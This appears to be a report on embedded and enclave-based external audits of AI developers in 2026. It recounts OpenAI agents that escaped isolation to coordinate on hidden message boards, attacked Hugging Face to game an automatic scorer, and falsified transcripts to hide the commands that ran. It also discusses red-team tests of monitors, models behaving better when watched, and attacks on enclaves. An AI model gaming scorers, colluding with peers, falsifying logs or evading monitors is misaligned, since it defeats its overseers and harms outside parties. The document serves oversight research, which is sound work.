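Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an important objection in its title. Companies have promised to let outsiders work inside, but it is not yet clear how anyone can ensure that the results are useful. Giving evaluators a laptop and a badge does not show that a company is safe. It may even make the public too confident, if people hear that METR is working inside the company and assume that somebody has checked everything. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

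The speed assessment is a fair example of the difficulty. METR had more access than in its earlier reviews, but the public got a conclusion without most of the best evidence for it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a reply. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it tests AI models for developers, and Mowshowitz lists it among the four assessors that OpenAI took on in November, but its proposal can be judged on its merits.

 

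Under this proposal, the developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluators use their access to test them and publish the results. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch a certain kind of sabotage nine times out of ten. The evaluators can agree beforehand on what would count as a failure, attempt the sabotage on the real system, and publish the score but not the methods. After the developer fixes the problems, another team can repeat the test. METR's March exercise came close to this, and its result is easier to interpret than the estimate of research speed.

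Such a test needs access to the live system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Access is not evidence, as Brookings says, but there may be no good evidence about internal use without it.

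The reply works less well when a developer's claims are vague. METR could compare "Not yet by a factor of 2" with a private number, but "Our safeguards would probably limit the harm" is not specific enough for such a comparison. An evaluator who checks only the claims a company offers will also miss whatever the company has not thought to claim, so the team should spend some of its time on open-ended investigation.

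### What the three stages reveal about internal use

METR's work at Anthropic has produced the best available estimate of how much AI speeds up research. The range is wide and readers can't check much of the evidence, but METR measured the models' progress instead of relying on employees' impressions.

METR learned from the March exercise what happens when somebody tries to get past the monitoring, which it could not have learned from documents. The exercise lasted three weeks and covered some of the monitors. An overseer would want the test repeated on the rest, and again after each major change, along with a check of whether staff respond to the warnings in time.

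METR learned something about which models Anthropic runs internally from scores for unreleased models and the dates on which employees got access to those models. This is much more than an API account offers, but less than a full inventory, which would include intermediate checkpoints and versions with reduced safeguards. METR also got a general picture from interviews of the work models do, which is mostly writing code and setting up experiments for people. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Nobody has published a breakdown of which agents do which jobs.

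The answer on compute is weaker. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but an overseer also wants to know how much compute the finished models use to run. Anthropic withdrew the one planned check of how it divides its compute.

Neither the March exercise nor the speed assessment set out to examine the agents' permissions. The October terms should make this fairly easy, since a team with internal tools could pick an agent and look up what it can access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that every embedded assessment cover permissions, monitoring and alignment.

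Completeness remains the hardest of the seven. An evaluator in the building can ask a second employee when the first gives an incomplete answer, and may come across a project no document mentioned. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the speed assessment, and 15 interviews are few for a company of its size. The October terms help by encouraging employees to talk. They would help more if METR could choose its own interviewees and log samples, and if it published a list of every request Anthropic refused.

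## Outside investigators and assessors at OpenAI

METR has also worked on the premises of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying what the models had done and why. Their investigation produced an unusually detailed account of one incident. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. These agreements have a wider scope than the investigation, but OpenAI keeps tighter control over the assessors than Anthropic promised in October to keep over its own.

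### Six days with the transcripts

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of its hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July. It excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wanted full investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could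 establish the basic facts sooner.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. It did not let them query the research model behind most of the activity, and said that its own researchers could not use that model either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the situation with one detail changed, for example to see whether an agent with an easier task would also have joined the attack.

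Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free credits, but METR took no payment. METR says the agents were often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because it was one of the models OpenAI had been running in the hacking tests. Another company's model could check a sample of the work, but sending the transcripts to a competitor would raise the confidentiality problem again. Running an openly published model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem.

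The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of some project, when it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

### What the agents did

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

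Many of these agents had been given an exercise that was accidentally impossible to solve. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how it worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

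The agents were well organised. A few handed out assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing but would give the other agents useful information. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinator. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared project and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

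The most troubling finding for auditors is that some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they noticed were small tests. However, their search had missed at least one case they knew about, and a more elaborate falsification would be harder to detect. An auditor who relies on activity logs therefore has to ask whether the agents could alter them.

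The chains of thought were better evidence, because the agents showed no interest in manipulating them. METR isn't sure why, but suggests the agents may have learned not to care whether scorers read their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. Another developer's agents might behave differently.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Such a statement is almost no burden on the company and gives readers much more information than redaction marks alone.

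METR also admitted that its researchers knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which calls they would have made differently if OpenAI had been obliged to let them in.

### Three dismissals

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers and accused them of breaking its rules on confidential material. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups by 9 October.

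According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the firing but gave no further details. Korbak also said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

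OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Of the three, only Korbak has linked the dismissal to METR in the accounts ABC News reported.

The case could affect audits even if OpenAI was fully justified. Other employees know that a colleague lost a job and attributes this to contact with an auditor, and they may not know what contact was allowed. The three researchers wrote that they feared staff would no longer speak freely about safety. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the case by giving all staff a precise list of what they may tell an assessor.

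### Four assessors, four tasks

In September OpenAI had published principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains the two terms they rely on. A safety claim is a specific, testable statement about a model, with its conditions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed its conditions. The second check is particularly useful for internal use, where rules offer no protection unless staff follow them.

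The agreements of 16 November put part of this into practice. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which the company offers access "based on what each evaluation needs" to things such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align and control them, or to control their successors. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring records, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what behavior training rewards and one on evaluations, internal use and detection.

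METR is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts, so a badly designed score can train the model to cheat. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read the run's transcripts and monitoring records. Within that access, it sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another stress test of its monitors. METR's website lists an earlier test of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring, alongside the one at Anthropic.

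Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, assessing how well the company's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them used only internally, and to raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many old transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve each member of the team. A more complete assessment is due to follow in early 2027.

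Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs. This analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outside overseer can't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

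### What the assessors may publish

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI may request redactions. In Apollo's case, OpenAI may ask to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could study such a model for six weeks and find something alarming, but the public report would cover only released models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, so this is better than leaving the findings with the people who run the models. But it is still part of OpenAI's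 own governance, and no government or competing developer would learn of the problem.

The most unusual rule is that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI confirms it in writing. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

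This rule has a reasonable justification, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and confirmed facts are more reliable. But some of the facts an assessor most needs leave no records, such as an instruction given in a meeting or a concern that staff have stopped raising. Apollo also has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it asks for confirmation, so if only two people knew about the monitor, the company can probably guess who talked.

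Another restriction makes this worse. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This prevents the employees with the most reason to contact an assessor privately from doing so, and few are likely to try after the three dismissals. One remedy would be to let assessors take unconfirmed information straight to the board committee without naming the source.

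### Is this employee-like access?

In the pledge of 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat. Slack messages would show assessors the concerns that staff raise unprompted.

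Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

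The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He finds the claim about the accord plausible and welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to offer it. A pilot can reasonably start small, but OpenAI has not said when the access Altman promised will begin, so it is hard to tell whether the pilot is a step toward that access or a retreat from the promise.

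*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports two warnings about auditors getting too close to employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned in September that auditors with a badge and a desk make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need people more than documents, because an auditor with a million files and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. OpenAI's approval list doesn't resolve this tension, since assessors will still get to know the employees they work with, and OpenAI will have chosen those employees.

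### Why test before the final checkpoint?

Apollo Research began asking for embedded access well before the pilot. Until recently, most outside tests were done on a finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise during internal use, long before release. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

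Some evidence supports the last concern. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to be an AI company employee, the models were somewhat more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't visibly do so. The differences were small on average, and Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

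The Hugging Face case supports Apollo's point about timing, since agents were using message boards in training two months before the break-in. But testing earlier checkpoints might not have been enough. The attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing a channel and on many of them having impossible tasks. An assessor who tested one agent from a May checkpoint, alone and on a solvable exercise, could easily have missed it. Reading the training transcripts would have been more promising.

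Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

1. **Training did not reward subversion.** An assessor can inspect the tasks and scoring rules, and look for transcripts in which a model undermined its controls and scored well.
2. **Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.** This depends on how hard the testers tried and whether the model noticed them.
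3. **No model attempted subversion during internal use.** To check this, an assessor needs records of internal use that are both complete and genuine. The falsified transcripts show that neither can be assumed.
4. **The company would detect subversive reasoning.** The assessor can plant examples in the monitored traffic and see whether anyone responds.

The pilot uses a weaker version of the fourth claim. Apollo's original version was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the agreement with OpenAI covers only whether it would be "detectable". The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so their reasoning was detectable. OpenAI didn't detect it in time because its monitors of model reasoning were not running on those tests. A company could therefore satisfy the pilot's version of the claim and still repeat this failure.

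A single example can disprove any of the first three claims, but confirming them takes broad access, so a dispute in early December over the assessment's scope matters. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

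Apollo's first report was always going to cover training, so a narrow start would not be alarming in itself. But if Meinke is right about the full scope, the pilot can't do what both parties announced, because a clean result from one part of one model's training would reveal little about the rest of that training and nothing about internal use. At least the disagreement became public within three weeks, because Apollo has the right to describe its limits publicly.

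In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research had warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The evaluators' access is now in dispute. Six people is also a small team to assess four claims about a whole company in four months. OpenAI has promised to hear the findings, which is a weaker commitment than promising to delay training or withdraw a model until it has dealt with them.

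### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

The table compares what Anthropic announced for METR in October with the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to material | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, records and tools; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff not on the approved list |
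| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence (Apollo); intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Assessors may say how they affected the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are better for an overseer in every row. The difference in redaction is probably the most important, because almost everything an assessor sees inside a company is non-public. OpenAI's right to remove non-public information therefore covers nearly the whole report, and the outcome depends on its restraint. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", which could prove true at either company.

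### What an overseer learns about OpenAI's internal use

The August investigation identified the models behind one incident, including the unreleased one. The November assessors will see some other unreleased models but may not get a full list of them. The public won't see Transluce's results on models that stay internal.

The transcripts are excellent evidence of what agents do, including work that nobody assigned them. They also affect how an auditor should check permissions. OpenAI started the investigation period on 26 June because, by its account, that was when a model first gained administrator rights over software that its agents shared. A list of the permissions staff had granted would not have shown this, so an auditor has to compare that list with what agents have managed to do.

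An overseer should learn most about monitoring from the new agreements. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed in a large training run and may attack the monitors again. Apollo will study whether subversive reasoning is visible. None of the four announced tasks covers how much computing power internal models use or how much they speed up research. METR could repeat its Anthropic speed assessment at OpenAI, but it would need data on the performance of unreleased models over time.

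Between their first visit and their last, the investigators noted what data was missing and OpenAI supplied more. They verified that the final data contained the vast majority of the agents' activity related to the incident. This worked because the incident had clear limits and the agents had left two overlapping records, the message board and the transcripts. Ordinary internal use has no such limits, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

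## Running an audit inside a hardware enclave

The assessors at OpenAI must see confidential material to judge it, and OpenAI then has a say in how much they may repeat. With a hardware enclave, the auditor's tests can instead run on the developer's model inside a protected machine, which hides the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer.

An enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter its contents. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and can also protect the graphics chips, or GPUs, that run AI models. Apple already uses this technology commercially, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*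 describes how the company runs its private AI service on Google's cloud with protected Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, but a developer can see every question sent through its API. If those questions get into the next model's training data, that model may pass because it has already seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but they could still get into the training data by accident.

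Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for audits that examine more than a model's answers to questions. Its work on the subject goes back at least to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which examined how outsiders could study a model's internals securely. In 2026 Pour Demain set out an architecture in a white paper and tried parts of it with Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design and the trial on the website of Tinfoil, which has a commercial interest in enclaves.

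### An audit from start to finish

The developer brings the weights and the software that runs the model. The auditor brings the test questions and the program that asks them. Trask and colleagues have published a detailed procedure for a similar system, and an audit along those lines goes roughly like this:

1. **Agree on the code.** Both sides review and approve everything that will run, including the rules for what may come out.
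2. **Start the machine.** One side rents the hardware and launches the agreed software. The only special power this gives it is the power to switch the machine off.
3. **Check the attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the hardware records a fingerprint of it. The processor signs the list with a key that traces back to secrets its manufacturer put in the chip. Each side compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
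4. **Release the keys.** Only now does the developer let the enclave have the key to its encrypted weights, and the auditor the key to its questions. Both files travel over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. **Run the test.** The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
6. **Let the results out.** Software at the exit applies the agreed rules and sends the approved results to whoever is entitled to them. Then the enclave shuts down.

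A list of fingerprints is useful only to someone who knows which software each one belongs to. To establish this, somebody has to rebuild each layer from its source code and get an identical file. The Banbury reviewers worked on this matching problem for years. If the source code is public, a single independent rebuilder who gets a different fingerprint can reveal that the software was swapped. The chip's internal software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

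Agreeing on the code is harder when the code is secret too. The software that runs a model reveals the model's architecture, and the auditor's program may reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side could hide its sensitive lines. The enclave would guarantee that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor would then know that the hidden lines can't send its questions to the developer, even without knowing what they compute.

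This restriction prevents leaks better than it prevents cheating. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, and addition would certainly be an approved operation. A developer could therefore hide a few lines of code that make the model more cautious during the test. The auditor could ask the developer to run the identical code for its own staff and customers, but would then have to verify that the developer was doing so.

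### Whom each side still has to trust

According to Trask and colleagues, breaking a well-built enclave would require the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer to collude. The developer and the auditor therefore don't have to trust each other with their files, though both have to trust the hardware. The developer also needs the rules on what can leave the enclave to be strict enough, since an approved result could reveal more than intended.

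The auditor also has to confirm that the weights it tests are the ones the company runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but the enclave's signatures don't establish this on their own. If the software fingerprints the weights as it loads them, the auditor knows which file it tested, but still has to match it to the file on the company's working servers. Otherwise a developer could submit a better-behaved version of the model, and every signature would still be valid.

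Gloria Z warns that someone could build two quite different models with the same fingerprint if the fingerprinting scheme is careless, for example if it leaves the order of the numbers vague to hide the architecture.

An outsider who reads the published result can check that the agreed code ran, but still has to trust that the auditor chose a good test.

### Opening up a 744-billion-parameter model

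Pour Demain's design gives auditors four kinds of limited access to a model's internals. They can record activations, change activations to see how the model's answers change (steering), find out which of the model's specialised sub-networks (experts) handle a given input, and compute gradients.

For the trial, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an openly published model with about 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It attached vLLM-Lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies the model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that running the model with this tool was 33 to 38% slower inside the enclave. In ordinary use without the tool, they put the slowdown from Nvidia's protection at about 5 to 7%.

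The difference comes from how the processor controls the GPUs. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor. Software normally records this sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But a replay skips the code that vLLM-Lens uses to copy the activations, so recording has to be turned off. Every instruction then crosses the link between processor and GPU separately, and in an enclave that link is encrypted. The GPU's own calculations still run at nearly full speed.

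The post's timings make the causes easier to separate, but they appear to be for a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. For GLM-5.1 they give only percentages, 6.7% in ordinary use and 33.4% with the tool.

| How the model ran | Without enclave | In enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
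| Recording off, vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Switching off the recording causes nearly all of the slowdown, whether or not the tool is attached. It makes the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. An auditor who uses the tool in an enclave waits almost five times as long as an ordinary user outside one, but most of that delay would occur on an unprotected machine too. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a redesigned tool could turn the recording off only for the layers under study.

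Most audits could tolerate the delay because no user is waiting for a reply, but it would be a nuisance in a pre-release test that lasts only a few days.

The measurements are useful because few others exist. When Tinfoil (2026) looked for published figures on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, it found only one paper on several GPUs working together, and that paper had emulated part of the software. However, the trial put no secrets at risk, because GLM-5.1 has none. vLLM-Lens also covers only part of what an auditor might want. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the tool works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to.

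### How much may leave the machine?

An enclave protects the weights from people outside it, but the auditor's program runs inside. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends on what that program is allowed to read and send out.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" through which an auditor's program requests particular signals from the model without reading the raw parameters. It also proposes an egress pipeline, a controlled exit that limits how much information anyone could extract. The paper describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

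According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for production. The interface has yet to be built and tested, and the paper recommends starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. Pour Demain took a step towards this by running a real analysis tool, vLLM-Lens, in a real enclave and demonstrating the access controls from its white paper. But vLLM-Lens is designed to copy activations out, whereas the interface would have to restrict which ones an auditor can get.

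The obvious shortcut is to let auditors export the activations and study them at home. Some rough arithmetic rules this out. Suppose a model has 744 billion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte. Its weights fill 744 gigabytes (GB). Suppose also that it has 80 layers, that each layer produces 6,000 numbers per token, and that each number takes two bytes. These dimensions are invented, but reasonable for a large model. For each token, the activations take up

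*80 × 6,000 × 2 bytes = 960,000 bytes, or 0.96 megabytes (MB).*

A million tokens therefore produce 960 GB of activations, and the activations outgrow the weights after about 775,000 tokens. A million tokens isn't a large test, since it is only 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

An enclave that can output a file this large can also output the whole model. Activations and weights are both long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a filter would struggle to tell them apart. A thief who had tampered with the auditor's program could copy the weights into a file labelled "activations".

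Genuine activations are also dangerous because they contain a million examples of each layer's input and output. A competitor could use these to train a copy of each layer separately, which is probably much easier than imitating a whole model from its replies.

Auditors rarely need so much. The table gives the size of some possible exports from the same 2,000 replies.

| What leaves the enclave | Size |
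|---|---|
| Activations from all layers, for every token | 960 GB |
| Activations from one layer, for every token | 12 GB |
| One layer, averaged over each reply | 24 MB |
| 256 numbers per reply | 1 MB |
| One two-byte score per reply | 4 kilobytes |

Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors used the 256 numbers. If such a detector runs inside the enclave, only its scores have to leave.

Capping the amount of data that auditors can export protects the weights very well. At 10 MB per audit, a thief would need more than 74,000 audits to carry out 744 GB of weights. The cap should apply to the combined exports from all audits of a model, because a thief could otherwise take part of the file in each audit.

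Small secrets are harder to protect this way. A description of the model's architecture fits on one page, which is far smaller than 10 MB and might even fit into the scores. If each score from 0 to 100 is stored in two bytes, it needs only seven of the 16 bits. The nine spare bits in each of 2,000 scores could hide about 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of text. The exit software should therefore round every score and reject anything in an unexpected format. The developer can also keep training methods and research plans out of the enclave, since running the model doesn't require them.

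Both sides should agree before the test on rules for what may leave the enclave, and software should apply them automatically. A developer's employee who inspected each result would learn about the test and might be tempted to block bad news, while an auditor's employee could let too much out. The software should also count what it blocks and include that number in the signed result, so the auditor can report that something is missing.

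### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit, has developed software called PySyft for enclave audits and tried it with AI developers and government institutes. In 2024 it ran a small test with Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own. The model was GPT-2, which was tiny by 2024 standards, and according to Trask and colleagues the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The trial exposed missing security features at no risk to either side. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could still cite only an evaluation of a small language model, and they made confidential evaluations at scale a research priority.

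On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, in an enclave. The research institute AVERI tested it first, using questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

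Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, are open about the compromises:

- Google would have needed too much engineering to rewrite the model's software using only public components. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confine it to approved operations, and accepted this.
- Outsiders could read the source code of the protected operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys.
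- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- The test used a single GPU. The largest models need many machines working together.

AVERI therefore relied on a Google data centre, Google code it had only partly seen, and an attestation that Google had checked to keep its questions hidden from Google. A dishonest Google would have had several ways to get the questions. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on an API, because the questions no longer pass through systems where an employee might log them by mistake and a later training run might include them. Such accidents are probably more common than deliberate theft of test questions.

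The pilot was less of a test of protecting the weights, because they stayed on Google's machines, as they would have with an API, and the testers needed only the model's answers. Nobody has yet publicly combined the two trials by letting an outsider examine the internals of a secret frontier model in an enclave.

Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review, no longer computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have built. Some groundwork exists. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for serving AI models from enclaves.

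### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, sometimes with attacks that require physical access. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025 that works on the latest protected virtual machines from both Intel and AMD. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those machines, so the researchers could defeat its attestation too. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a small, cheap device that an attacker can install in a server's memory within minutes. The device makes the processor read old data as though it were new, and on Intel machines the researchers used it to forge attestations.

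Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious operator of certain AMD machines could read and change protected memory or forge an attestation. *SKYFALL* reports extracting data from AMD's protected machines through a side channel, meaning the traces a calculation leaves in the processor. A user can also verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the user's connection, and none prevented this.

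A forged attestation is the worst of these failures for an audit, because the developer would release its weights to an unprotected machine, or the auditor would sign off on a test that did not run as agreed.

These findings weaken the argument that an operator needs the chip maker's help to cheat, because an operator with a device like DDRop can do it alone. Intel and AMD reply that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a customer worried about a curious employee at a large cloud company, but much less reassuring when the operator is the company under audit.

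In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI values enclaves as an additional layer of defence but considers them insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. It advises users who face this threat to use enclaves on dedicated hardware rather than shared machines run by providers they can't trust. It also warns that enclaves are very difficult to use securely.

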